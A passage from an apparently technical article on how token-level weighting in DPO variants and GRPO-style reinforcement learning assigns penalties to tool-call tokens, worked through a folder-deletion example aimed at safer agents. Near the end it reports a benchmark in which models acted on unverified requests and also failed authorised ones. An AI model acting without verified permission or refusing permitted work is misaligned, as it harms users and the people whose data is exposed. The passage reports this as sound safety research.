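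TI-DPO averaged 62.3 across three base models and six benchmarks, compared with 57.7 for DPO. Some of the gain comes from a second loss term, which compares a newly generated response with the preferred and rejected ones. When Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model without that term, its reliability score fell from 86.8 to 83.0. Replacing the token weights with uniform ones lowered the score to 80.0, and random weights lowered it to 78.0. TI-DPO did less well in outside experiments for *GAW-PO*, where the version without the second term averaged 40.91 over 11 benchmarks, slightly below DPO's 41.02.

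### Stressing what the responses share

Optimal transport, the basis of the method by Li and colleagues, is a mathematical way of finding the cheapest plan for moving one distribution onto another. Their method, OTPO, represents each token by its vector in the model's last layer and sets the cost of matching two tokens to the distance between their vectors. It then looks for the matching $\Gamma$ that minimises

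$$\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}M_{ij} + \epsilon_1 \sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\log\Gamma_{ij} + \epsilon_2\left[\text{KL}(\Gamma\mathbf{1}, \mathbf{1}) + \text{KL}(\Gamma^{\top}\mathbf{1}, \mathbf{1})\right].$$

$M_{ij}$ is the distance between token $i$ of the preferred response and token $j$ of the rejected one. The second term spreads the matching over several tokens, and the last term keeps each token's total weight close to 1. A token's weight is the sum of its matches, rescaled so that the weights in each response add up to the length of the shorter response.

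Tokens with a close match in the other response therefore get more weight. Li and colleagues chose this weighting because they reason that when a model answers the same question twice, the parts that agree are likely to address the question, while the rest may be padding or incidental wording. In a dangerous tool call, however, the part that matters is where the two versions differ.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose each token can match only its counterpart, and ignore the spreading term. The best weight for a pair of tokens at distance $d$ is then $e^{-d/(2\epsilon_2)}$ before rescaling. The first nine tokens of the two deletions have identical vectors, so their distance is zero. If the closing tokens are also at distance zero and `build` and `data` are $2\epsilon_2$ apart, then after rescaling each shared token has a weight of 1.05 and `data` has 0.39.

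The extra weight on `delete` cancels out, so the harm comes from underweighting the decisive token, which gets less than half the weight it has under DPO. The closing tokens also become relatively more important. In the earlier calculation, a safe call started to lose probability once more than about 50 tokens followed the edit. With these weights, the limit would be about 18 tokens.

OTPO still performed well on the tasks it was tested on. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, it raised the length-adjusted win rate by between 2.6% and 10.9% compared with DPO. In summarisation, its win rate was 8.6% above that of the best alternative. The paper reports no tests on structured outputs or on pairs that differ by one small edit.

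### Asking the model to judge

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, prompt the reference model to compare the two responses and output a single letter for the better one. *Attention* is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. They weight each token of both responses by how much attention the model gives it when it processes the letter. They then swap the responses and average the results, so that the order matters less. The method needs only two extra passes through the model for each pair of responses.

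Of these rules, this one intuitively seems the most likely to give the path a high weight. A model that correctly prefers the safe deletion must rely on the folder name, since nothing else differs. The weights can also be very uneven. In rejected responses, which averaged 235 tokens for one of the two models, the highest weight was typically about 28 times the average weight.

For the same model, the tokens that received the most weight are less reassuring, because seven of the top ten were words of judgement such as "Yes", "No", "True" and "Negative". That is sensible for a dataset with many classification questions, where such a word may be the whole answer. But in a deletion call, the closest equivalent is `=true`, which is the same in both versions. Attention is also only a rough guide to what determined a verdict, because the information about the folder may already have spread to later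 tokens.

Training could also lower the probability of the tool name. The judge reads the two calls as separate passages, so its attention to `delete` may differ between them. If the weight on `delete` were 1.0 in the safe call and 1.3 in the dangerous one, the net weight would be −0.3. A trainer could avoid this by giving all tokens before the edit the same weight in both calls. Huang and colleagues trained on general chat data, and the method beat SimPO by up to 4 points on AlpacaEval.

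### Masking common tokens

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, set token weights by frequency alone. They count the tokens in 4,000 training pairs and give a weight of zero to any token that makes up more than 0.2% of the text. This masks about 50 entries in a vocabulary of many thousands, mostly punctuation, digits and words such as "the". These entries account for 36% to 41% of the text in new responses, depending on the tokenizer.

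With the published lists, `build` and `data` both keep their full weight. But the lists for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 include the double quotation mark, which is the decisive token when a path stops too early. In the fourteen-token example, the quotation mark and comma form one token, which would not be masked, but the signal would be lost with a tokenizer that separates them. Digits are also a problem if Qwen's tokenizer splits the number in `shard10` into separate digits, because the safe call then has `0` where the dangerous one has a quotation mark, and both are on the list.

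Counting tokens in tool calls instead of chat would protect `delete` from the penalty, because it would certainly be common enough to mask. But it could also mask `data`. In calls of 14 tokens, a folder name crosses the 0.2% threshold once it appears in about 3% of them. A trainer who wrote many dangerous examples about the same important folder would end up masking its name.

The method raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 50.4% to 53.1%. The threshold must be chosen carefully, since masking about 25 entries gave 48.2% and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both worse than DPO. Saini and colleagues also masked 50 random entries and got 50.2%, but this is a weak control because most vocabulary entries are rare, so the random mask probably removed very little text. By the researchers' count for Qwen's tokenizer, about 21,000 random entries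 cover as much text as 52 frequent ones.

### Comparing gradients

The rules so far try to measure whether a token is important. *GAW-PO* asks instead whether penalising a token would undo something that the preferred responses teach. For each rejected token, it calculates the gradient

$$g^-_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t}),$$

which is the change in the model's parameters that would make the token more likely. A penalty moves the parameters the opposite way. The method compares $g^-_t$ with two other directions. One, $g^+_{\text{pair}}$, would make the preferred response in the same pair more likely. The other, $g^+_{\text{global}}$, is the average of these directions over the whole dataset. The score and the weight are

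$$s_t = \max\big(g^-_t \cdot g^+_{\text{pair}},\; g^-_t \cdot g^+_{\text{global}}\big), \qquad w^-_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right).$$

A positive score means a penalty would work against the preferred responses, so the token gets a weight below 0.5, while a negative score gives a weight above 0.5. The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the weights stay between 0.27 and 0.73. Every token in the preferred response keeps a weight of 1.

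Calculating a separate gradient for every token across 7 billion parameters would take far too much computation, so the researchers attach a small adapter with about 160 million parameters to the frozen model and measure gradients only there. They don't need to store any token's full gradient, because one pass in the direction of $g^+_{\text{pair}}$ gives its dot product with every rejected token's gradient at once. A second pass does the same for $g^+_{\text{global}}$. The token weights then stay fixed while the whole model trains.

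In one of the paper's examples, which resembles a tool call, the model extracts drug combinations from a sentence and returns them as a JSON list. The rejected answer lists a gene and a laboratory technique as a drug combination. The tokens that began this invented entry got high weights. The tokens that completed it got low weights, as did the correctly copied drug names and the JSON structure.

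For the build-folder pair, suppose again that training can adjust each logit separately, and that `delete` has probability 0.99 and only one alternative. The table shows the weights in the dangerous call, first using only the comparison within the pair and then with an average direction. This direction is unrelated to either token, so it gives a score of zero.

| Token | Score within the pair | Weight from the pair alone | Weight with the average direction |
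|---|---|---|---|
| `delete` | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| `data` | −0.48 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The rule gives the path token `data` more weight than `delete` in both columns, but by less than a factor of two. The weight on `data` drops to 0.50 in the last column because the formula takes the larger of the two scores. A token gets a weight above 0.5 only if penalising it agrees with both its own pair and the average direction. If the dataset contains many requests where `data` is the right folder, the average direction could support `data` and weaken the penalty further.

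The effect on the tool name may be more useful. Every token in the preferred call has a weight of 1, so the net weight on `delete` is +0.51 or +0.73. Training on the pair therefore makes the tool name more likely, much as an anchor term would. A trainer should check that the agent doesn't start deleting things too readily, especially when the target is unclear.

### How well gradient comparison works

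The researchers trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on about 209,000 preference pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. *GAW-PO* averaged 41.99, compared with 41.02 for DPO and 41.34 for TIS-DPO, the best of the alternatives. It came first on eight benchmarks. TIS-DPO did better on a mathematics competition and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and IPO, a variant of DPO, did better on another mathematics test. On GPQA, *GAW-PO* scored 29.8, below the model's score of 31.5 before preference training.

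Two benchmarks account for nearly three-quarters of the 0.97-point average gain over DPO: a reasoning test (49.8 against 45.5) and a coding test (24.8 against 21.4). Some of the gain may come from the learning rate, which was 0.00001 for the new method and a fifth of that for DPO. When both methods trained at the higher rate, they behaved similarly at ordinary values of $\beta$.

The evidence is better at low values of $\beta$, where both methods used the same rate. DPO did best at about 0.02 and got rapidly worse below that. At 0.002, the DPO-trained model lost almost all its ability, while *GAW-PO* had its best result, an average of 47.8. With $\beta$ that low, DPO's updates hardly shrink, because the ratio between the two responses' probabilities would have to change by a factor of $3^{500}$ to halve them.

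Most of this stability doesn't depend on picking the right tokens. When the researchers gave every rejected token the same weight of 0.489, the average at $\beta = 0.002$ was still 45.7. That control is the same as the *DPO-Shift* loss with a factor of 0.489, which probably explains its stability.

Choosing tokens by their gradients added another 2.1 points. Random weights with about the same average did worse than uniform ones, scoring 44.5. More than half of the 2.1 points came from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where gradient weights scored 75.4, uniform weights 62.4 and random weights 53.9. This result is encouraging for tool calls because in both code and tool calls, most of a wrong answer is usually correct and one bad token can spoil it.

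Calculating the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run, but a trainer can reuse the weights for every later run on the same data. That much compute is hard to justify for minimal-edit pairs, because a text comparison finds the decisive token with almost none. Gradient comparison makes more sense when the two responses are written differently, as with the `chmod` and `find` commands. NTHR, a related method for reinforcement learning, approximates the comparison with less compute.

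The next table applies each rule to the wrong folder and to the path that stops at `/srv/app`. A weight of 1 means the same emphasis as in DPO, except for TI-DPO, where 1 is the average weight within the call.

| Rule | Weight on `data` | Weight on the closing quote after `/srv/app` | Net weight on `delete`, wrong-folder pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| TIS-DPO | Up to 1.65 | Up to 1.65 | 0 if the two models agree about the tool |
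| TI-DPO | 1.3 from the bell curve, probably little from the gradient | 1.2 from the bell curve, probably little from the gradient | About 0 |
| OTPO | Below 1 | Probably below 1 | About 0 |
| Attention | Possibly high | Possibly high | Unknown |
| Masking common tokens | 1, or 0 if the folder name is common | 0 if the quote is a separate token | 0 |
| *GAW-PO* | 0.50 to 0.73 | About the same | +0.51 to +0.73 |

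### TTPA and tool calls

*TTPA* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies token-level methods to tool calls, but only to create the training pairs. As the model writes a call, the method compares the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. If another token is almost as likely as the top one, the model also completes the call from that token. This produces several versions of the call that branch where the model was uncertain. The best version becomes the preferred response, and the others become rejected ones. The model then trains on these pairs with ordinary DPO, which gives every token a weight of 1.

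This is a good way to find frequent mistakes, since the rejected calls are ones the model might have made. It would not find the deletion of the data folder, because `data` is much less likely than `build`.

The scoring needs changing before anyone uses it for safety. It checks each call for a broken format, a wrong tool name, missing or invalid parameters, and parameters with the wrong type or value. In the paper's worked example, a hotel search for New York instead of Malaga scores 0.9 out of 1, while a call with a misspelt tool name scores 0.18. Deletions need the opposite order, because a misspelt tool name normally causes an error message, while a wrong folder can destroy the customers' records. If none of the sampled calls were correct, the program could select the call that deletes the wrong folder as the preferred response.

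Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,550 pairs. On their own test set, its accuracy in filling in parameter values rose from 46.3% to 74.2%. On one part of ToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, its average pass rate rose from 46.3% to 86.0%. On the Berkeley leaderboard, its score rose from 84.2% to 87.5% when it had one tool available but fell from 83.3% to 82.4% when it had several.

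These gains can't be attributed to the token-level sampling, because the only ablation compares the untrained model with the complete method, which also includes a new way of writing the training tasks. A fairer test would train one model on pairs that branch at uncertain tokens and another on the same number of pairs from independently sampled calls, then compare how often each model makes dangerous calls and how often it uses the same tools safely.

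## Token-level penalties in reinforcement learning

In preference training, a trainer chooses which calls to compare. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own calls and a grader often scores only the finished attempt, so the training method needs a rule for dividing one score among hundreds of tokens. Each token's share is its *advantage*, a signed weight that determines how strongly training reinforces or suppresses that token. The studies below trained models to answer questions, solve mathematics problems, write code or shop online. They measured task success, not catastrophic calls, so applying their findings to safety is an inference. The deletion examples are calculations from the studies' formulas.

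### One score for every token

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a widely used method in which the model makes several attempts at the same request. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token that the model wrote in attempt $i$ gets the same advantage.

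Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the build-folder request. Seven clear the right folder and get a reward of 1, and the eighth deletes the data folder and gets 0. Each token in the successful attempts gets an advantage of +0.38, and each token in the failed one gets −2.65. The −2.65 applies even to `delete`, the brackets and any earlier step in which the agent correctly listed the folder's contents. A single failure among $G$ attempts gets $-\sqrt{G-1}$, so the penalty grows with group size. But if all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

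The advantage multiplies the gradient of $\log p$, which is small for tokens the model gives a high probability. If `delete` has a probability of 0.99 and `data` has 0.0001, the pushes on their logits are about 0.026 and 2.65. GRPO also uses clipping, which stops pushing a token down once its probability has fallen by a set fraction, often 20%, since the model generated the attempt. This limit resets with the next batch of attempts.

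Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that with rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO amounts to a weighted comparison between correct and incorrect attempts. The contributions of shared tokens can therefore cancel, as they do in a preference pair. If each of eight attempts consists of the call alone, `delete` has the same context every time. With seven correct attempts and one incorrect, its advantages add up to 7 × 0.378 − 2.646 = 0.

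Agents rarely produce such uniform groups. They write different reasoning before each call, make different numbers of calls and read different results, so the contexts differ and the cancellation is at best approximate. In mathematics experiments, Deng and colleagues applied a single GRPO update to one question at a time and found that some correct answers became less likely. The questions with the smallest gains had incorrect attempts that were nearly right, or that had the right answer in the wrong format.

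### Why tool calls can lose credit

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) works out when tool calls as a whole receive more penalty than reward. It studies a multi-turn version of GRPO that counts each attempt's reward once per turn when computing $\mu$ and $\sigma$. A turn is one stretch of text that the model writes between tool results.

Let $m_i$ be the number of tool-call tokens in attempt $i$ and $N$ the number of tokens the model wrote in the whole group. Let $M^+$ and $M^-$ be the numbers of turns in the correct and incorrect attempts. Every token in a correct attempt then has an advantage of $\sqrt{M^-/M^+}$, and every token in an incorrect one has $-\sqrt{M^+/M^-}$. Adding these up over the tool-call tokens gives the net tool credit:

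$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i A_i = \frac{\sqrt{M^+M^-}}{N}\left(\bar m^+ - \bar m^-\right).$$

Here $\bar m^+$ and $\bar m^-$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect attempts. The credit is negative exactly when incorrect attempts have more tool-call tokens per turn, even if most attempts succeed.

A hypothetical group of four attempts shows how this happens. In three attempts, the agent makes one call and then answers correctly. In the fourth, it makes three calls and answers incorrectly. Each call has 14 tokens.

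| | Three correct attempts together | One incorrect attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 6 | 4 |
| Tool-call tokens | 42 | 42 |
| Tool-call tokens per turn | 7 | 10.5 |
| Advantage of each token | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| Sum over tool-call tokens | +34.3 | −51.4 |

Three-quarters of the attempts succeeded, but the tool calls still lose 17.1 overall. If all six calls use the same tool, its name appears three times in the successful attempts and three times in the failed one, for a net weight of −1.22. The calls in the failed attempt may have been fine, since the mistake could have been in the final answer.

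The loss also depends on how training averages over tokens. Many implementations average over all tokens in a batch, which gives long attempts more influence. Suppose each turn in the example has 50 tokens. Averaging over all 500 tokens gives a tool credit of −0.034. Averaging within each attempt first, then over the four attempts, gives +0.021.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* compared these two averages on 500 batches from one training run, which taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve maths problems with a Python tool. Length weighting turned positive tool credit negative in 368 batches (73.6%) and negative credit positive in only five. During the run, the share of tool calls that ran successfully fell from an average of 69.4% in the first 200 steps to 48.4% in the remaining 300. Accuracy peaked at 39.0% and ended at 26.6%, below the 35% of a model trained without tools.

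The share of attempts with at least one tool call rose slightly, from 67.8% to 72.1%, while the quality of the calls got worse. A trainer who only counted calls would have missed the problem. The model called the tool again after 89.4% of first calls that failed, compared with 11.9% of those that succeeded, and these retries added to the penalties. Even a retry that fixed the first error received a negative advantage when the final answer was wrong.

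These results come from one run, and the 73.6% comes from recalculating the credit on existing batches, not from training a second model with the other average. Net credit also sums the advantages without accounting for the small gradients of confident tokens, so a negative value doesn't prove that the tool name became less likely.

In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a 7-billion-parameter model that already used a Python tool and trained it for about 150 more updates with each average. Averaging within each attempt first left the model at 4.01 tool calls per attempt, close to its initial 3.87. With averaging over all tokens, calls fell to 2.18 per attempt, and the share of responses cut off at the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3%.

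In another experiment by Hu and colleagues, ordinary GRPO made the same kind of model stop calling the tool within about 200 steps. They also trained a model only on its successes, with no negative advantages to penalise failures, and it made no tool calls either. Its accuracy was 9.8%, compared with 36.2% for the version that also learned from failures. Removing penalties altogether is therefore not a reliable way to preserve tool use.

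### Correct searches inside failed attempts

Search agents provide more direct evidence that GRPO can suppress good calls. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. All four models tested with ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps.

In the most closely examined run, the probability of correct responses first stayed flat while the reward rose. The probability then fell slowly between about steps 60 and 120, while the reward kept rising. After that, it fell sharply, the gradients grew and training broke down. GRPO is supposed to make correct responses more likely, so this fall is a case of likelihood displacement.

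One cause was that failed attempts often began well. By about step 140, the first search in roughly 60% of failed attempts retrieved the same documents as a successful attempt's search. GRPO still penalised those searches because the final answers were wrong. The probability of the first search fell faster than that of the text after it, even though the searches were improving.

The decline sped up partly because, as with the log penalty, each penalty has a stronger effect as tokens become less likely. The number of valid searches and the response length barely changed before the collapse, so warning signs appeared earlier in the log-probabilities than in behaviour.

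Deng and colleagues prevented the collapse with an anchor term. For each action in an attempt with a positive or zero advantage, let $\Delta_k$ be the amount by which the log-probability of token $k$ has fallen since the model wrote it. The added loss, before averaging and weighting, is

$$\mathbf{1}\!\left[\sum_k \Delta_k > 0\right]\sum_k \max(0, \Delta_k).$$

The bracket equals 1 if the action as a whole has become less likely and 0 otherwise. When it is 1, the loss acts only on the tokens that lost probability. With this term, the average score of the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on seven question-answering tests rose from 0.336, the best result before collapse, to 0.441. A much weaker version of the term only delayed the collapse, from about step 200 to step 220.

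For a deletion tool, this term could keep the probability of the tool name from falling in successful calls without weakening the penalty on `data`. But like DPO-Positive, it checks the call as a whole, so a rise in the probability of `build` can hide a fall in the probability of `delete`. Checking each token separately would detect the fall.

### Separating the path from the tool name

Several methods change the advantages themselves so that they differ between tokens in the same attempt. We check whether each one would penalise `data` more than `delete` when both appear in the same bad call.

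Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepAgent*, use a method called ToolPO that gives each attempt two advantages. One reflects whether the attempt succeeded and applies to every token. The other reflects the quality of the agent's actions and applies only to tool calls and to the commands that compress the agent's memory:

$$A(y_t) = A_{\text{success}} + M(y_t)\,A_{\text{action}}.$$

The mask $M(y_t)$ is 1 on every token of the tool call and 0 elsewhere, so `delete` and `data` get the same advantage. ToolPO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If both rewards in the group of eight deletions are 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for the failed one, every token in the failed call gets an advantage of −1.75, while the reasoning before it gets −0.875. The mask therefore doubles the penalty on the tool name as well as on the path.

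The action reward also needs to change before anyone uses it for safety. It adds up the correct calls in an attempt, and a wrong call adds nothing. An attempt with five correct calls and one catastrophic deletion could therefore score above the group's average, and the deletion would receive a positive action advantage. For ordinary tool use, removing the mask modestly lowered the average score on four benchmarks, from 48.1 to 46.1.

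*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead masks the turns before the mistake. The model reviews its attempt, picks the turn where things went wrong, and tries again from that turn with written guidance. Training uses both attempts, with the guidance removed, and gives zero weight to the turns they share. The paper tests the method on household, shopping, science and mathematics tasks.

This would protect a correct directory listing that came before a bad deletion. But the mask ends where the faulty turn begins, so it protects neither `delete` nor `data`. R3L protects the tool name another way, by increasing the advantages of successful attempts. When half the attempts succeed, the failures have an advantage of −1 and the best successes have +3. If the failed call and the corrected one have the same context up to the folder name, `delete` gets a net weight of +2, which acts much like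 an anchor term.

On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the mask lowered the average reward on the household tasks from 0.928 to 0.914, while removing the extra weight on successes lowered it to 0.881. The mask had the smallest effect of the method's three components. Like the mask in *Marco-o1 v2*, it may be blocking updates that would mostly have helped the shared text.

NTHR, the method that Deng and colleagues developed in their mathematics work, comes closer to separating the two tokens. It estimates how much a penalty on each token of a failed attempt would lower the probability of the correct attempts in the same group. The score for a token in a failed attempt is

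$$s = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \,(h_k \cdot h),$$

where the sum runs over every token in the correct attempts. The vectors $h$ and $h_k$ are the model's internal states just before the penalised token and before each correct token. The factor $\alpha_k$ measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. NTHR reduces or removes the penalty on tokens whose score exceeds a threshold.

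We can apply this to the deletion by taking $\alpha_k$ to be the dot product of the two prediction errors and ignoring influence between different positions. At the tool name, the failed and successful calls have identical errors, so `delete` has a positive score. At the folder name, the errors of `data` and `build` have a negative dot product, so `data` has a negative score. NTHR would keep the penalty on `data`, as a safety trainer would want.

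However, the tool name might still receive the full penalty. The threshold depends on the average influence that tokens in correct attempts have on each other. If each shared token has a probability of 0.99 and one alternative, `delete` scores about 0.0002 per correct attempt. This is below the standard threshold of about 0.00024, so `delete` would keep its full penalty. Lowering the threshold by 20% would prevent this.

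NTHR raised average scores on five mathematics tests by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The largest gain came from five more correct answers out of 40 on one competition and one more on another, while the combined score on the other three tests fell. Removing every penalty from a mathematics model's training lowered its average from 41.1 to 39.8.

### Finding the tokens behind each reward

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRTPO, which looks for the tokens that determine each reward when a model is trained with several graders, such as one for a tool call's format and one for its correctness. Each grader checks the response against some information, such as a reference call. The model processes its own response twice, once with all the graders' information in the prompt and once with one grader's information removed. A token counts as relevant to that grader's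 reward if the removal changes the model's prediction at that position.

Let $q_t$ be the distance between the two predictions at position $t$, and $\bar q$ its average over the response. The method multiplies the advantage by

$$w_t = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}.$$

The main experiments use $\beta = 0.5$, which gives every token at least half its ordinary advantage, so tokens are softly weighted rather than masked.

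In one SQL example, the model writes `>=` instead of `>`, and most of the penalty falls on `>= 30`. A trainer would want the same for a dangerous argument. In tool calls, function names and JSON syntax received about a fifth of the replay distance that an even split would give them, which corresponds to about 60% of their ordinary advantage when $\beta = 0.5$. Most of the remaining replay distance fell on the reasoning that chose the call, which is useful if the agent picked the wrong folder while reasoning.

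A rare slip is harder for the method to find, because $q_t$ compares the predictions at a position and ignores which token the model wrote there. A model that already gives `build` a probability of 0.98 changes its prediction very little when given the reference call. Suppose `build` rises to 0.999 as `dist` and `data` fall, and each of the other thirteen tokens rises from 0.99 to 0.999. The weights are then about 1.26 for `data` and 0.98 for `delete`, so the method barely distinguishes them.

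A trainer could improve this by giving the folder its own reward. If the two prompts differ only in whether they name the correct folder, predictions should change almost only at the folder name. For a 14-token call, the formula would give `data` a weight of 7.5 and each other token 0.5, before the method caps concentrated weights.

On tool-calling tests, MRTPO's final accuracy was only slightly higher than that of the same training with uniform weights, but it learned the required format much faster. After ten steps, it used the format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% for uniform weights. For a 7-billion-parameter model writing SQL, average accuracy was 73.2% with MRTPO's weights, 71.6% with uniform weights and 71.0% when Zhai and colleagues shuffled MRTPO's weights within each response. Because shuffling removed the gain, the benefit came from putting the weights on the right tokens.

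### Raising the average advantage

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* proposes a remedy called *transition-aware credit assignment* (TACA), which computes the mean advantage over all tool-call tokens in a group. If the mean is negative, TACA raises it to zero by adding the same amount to each of those tokens' advantages, without identifying the bad token.

In the group of four attempts above, the 84 tool-call tokens have a mean advantage of −0.204. TACA adds 0.204 to each, so tokens in correct attempts get +1.02 and those in the incorrect one get −1.02. Within each call, the path and the tool name still get the same advantage. Over the whole group, though, the tool name's net weight rises from −1.22 to zero, because it appears three times in the correct attempts and three times in the incorrect one. An argument that appears only in the incorrect attempt keeps most of its penalty.

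This separation is useful, but it depends on averaging over the right calls. If an agent uses a search tool often and a deletion tool rarely, the mean over both could be zero while the deletion tool's own mean is well below zero, so a trainer would need to calculate a separate mean for each tool.

TACA also adds a small bonus for choosing to use a tool when attempts with tools do better, and it fine-tunes the model on calls from earlier successful attempts. With all three parts, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 4.6 points higher than with multi-turn GRPO. Removing the shift lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, and removing the fine-tuning lowered it by about the same amount. Using the fine-tuning for safety would require filtering out harmful calls, because an attempt can include one and still reach the right answer.

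The table compares the advantages of the two tokens within one failed call and lists changes that might separate them further, though none of the studies tested these changes.

| Method | Penalty on `data` compared with `delete` | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The same | Mask the shared tokens |
| ToolPO | The same | Apply the action advantage only to arguments |
| R3L | The same within the faulty turn | Extend the mask up to the first wrong token |
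| NTHR | The same, or larger if `delete` passes the threshold | Lower the threshold |
| MRTPO | About 1.3 times as large for a rare slip | Give the folder its own reward |
| TACA | The same | Shift only the tool name, with a mean for each tool |

### Confident and uncertain tokens

A less demanding approach uses each token's probability to decide whether to penalise it, so it needs no safe call for comparison. Hu and colleagues compare their method with contrastive REINFORCE with negative token filtering, which spares high-probability tokens in failed attempts and penalises the rest. In the build-folder call, a cut-off of 0.9 would spare all thirteen shared tokens and leave the penalty on `data`.

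Yang, Luo and colleagues, who trained models on logic puzzles, argue for the opposite choice. They say that unlikely tokens already have too much influence because their gradients are large, and propose weakening the updates from those tokens.

For tool calls, whether sparing confident tokens works well depends on how the mistake arises. It works well if `data` is a rare slip. But if the agent has already written that it will delete the data folder, `data` may have a probability of 0.99 by the time the agent writes the path, and the filter would spare the harmful token. The filter would also penalise any unusual but sensible choice in a failed attempt, such as asking the user to confirm the folder.

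Results so far are mixed for the method that spares confident tokens. On a set of simulated household tasks, it succeeded in 90.5% of familiar settings, compared with 78.6% for GRPO, but on mathematics it averaged 35.3%, slightly below GRPO's 36.3%. The standard version of *FlashREINFORCE*, which gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, did better than both, with 98.3% in the same household settings and 38.0% on mathematics. The methods differ in several other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of sparing confident tokens.

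Other methods weight tokens by *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the model is at a position:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

Entropy differs from the probability of the token that the model wrote, though the two are easy to confuse. At the folder name, where `build` has probability 0.98, `dist` 0.0199 and `data` 0.0001, the entropy is only about 0.10, compared with 0.69 for a choice between two equally likely words in the agent's reasoning. A method that trained only on high-entropy positions would therefore train on many harmless choices of wording and probably skip the folder name, even when the model had written `data` there.

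### Using the group to find the decisive token

GRPO has an advantage over these filters that the studies don't exploit. A group that contains a dangerous call often contains a safe call for the same request, so the trainer can compare the two and find the decisive tokens directly. The harm can then have its own masked advantage:

$$A_t = A_{\text{task}} + m_t\,A_{\text{harm}},$$

where $m_t$ is 1 at a decisive token and 0 elsewhere, and $A_{\text{harm}}$ is negative.

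The mask has little effect if the task reward penalises the same mistake. The attempt that deletes the data folder leaves the build folder in place, so it fails the task, and ordinary GRPO gives every token in it an advantage of −2.65. To avoid this, the trainer could compute task advantages from the other seven attempts only and set the dangerous attempt's task advantage to zero. All seven succeeded, so their task advantages are also zero, and the only update from the group is the penalty on `data`. The trainer would still need an anchor term to keep that update from changing the tool name's probability through shared parameters.

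Masking tokens in reinforcement learning can also destabilise training. Hu and colleagues dropped individual tokens whose probabilities had changed too much since the model wrote them. Accuracy on a mathematics competition reached 51.9% and then fell to 26.3% by step 1,237, whereas dropping entire attempts by the same measure kept training stable for 2,160 steps. Their mask removed stale data, not harmful arguments, so a mask on dangerous arguments may behave differently. But the collapse came late enough that a short trial would not have shown it.

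## Dangers the argument tokens do not show

Penalising an argument makes sense only if the argument itself makes the call dangerous. Sometimes the same call would be correct in other circumstances, or the agent chose the wrong target well before writing the path.

### The same call in two contexts

Suppose the user asks the agent to wipe the data folder before a move to a new server. If last night's backup succeeded, `delete_path(path="/srv/app/data", recursive=true)` is the correct call. If the backup failed, the same tokens would delete the only copy of the customers' records, so the agent should report the failure and ask what to do.

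If a trainer collects examples of both the dangerous and the safe situation but leaves the backup log out of the transcripts, the model would see identical text in both. The log penalty on the dangerous example and fine-tuning on the safe one would then cancel on every token, as they do on a shared tool name. A mask doesn't help, because the penalty and fine-tuning still act on the same token in the same context.

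If one situation is more common, it wins. Suppose a fraction $q$ of DPO pairs prefer asking to deleting, and the rest prefer deleting to asking. With $\Delta$ as the margin in favour of deleting, the average loss is

$$-(1-q)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - q\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

which is lowest when

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

With equal numbers of each pair, $\Delta$ is zero and training doesn't change the odds of deleting rather than asking. If one backup in ten fails and $\beta = 0.1$, $\Delta$ is about 22, which multiplies those odds by about 3.5 billion. The agent learns to delete almost every time, including when the backup has failed.

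*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents do when they can't see the fact that decides whether they should act. It contains 135 pairs of scenarios. The two scenarios in each pair have the same user request, document, tool and resource. They differ only in one field supplied by the surrounding software, such as whether the software has verified the author of a memo that asks for a client's contact list. The agent should act in one scenario and refuse in the other.

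With that field hidden, ten frontier models acted in both halves of 55% of the pairs. They got both halves right in 5.8%, but only through random variation, because the two inputs in each pair were identical. When the models could see who wrote each document and what the session permitted, they got both halves right in 49% of pairs but still failed 37% of the authorised requests.

A trainer also has to make sure the deployed agent will see the fact. Siu and colleagues examined four related open-source agent systems and found that none gave the model information about the user's permissions.

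### Changing the context and keeping the call

The remedy is to train on pairs that include the deciding fact, with the call kept the same. In the earlier simplified model, where training changes only the token vectors, rewarding `delete` in a safe context $h_s$ and penalising it in a dangerous context $h_d$ changes its vector by

$$\eta(1-p)(h_s - h_d).$$

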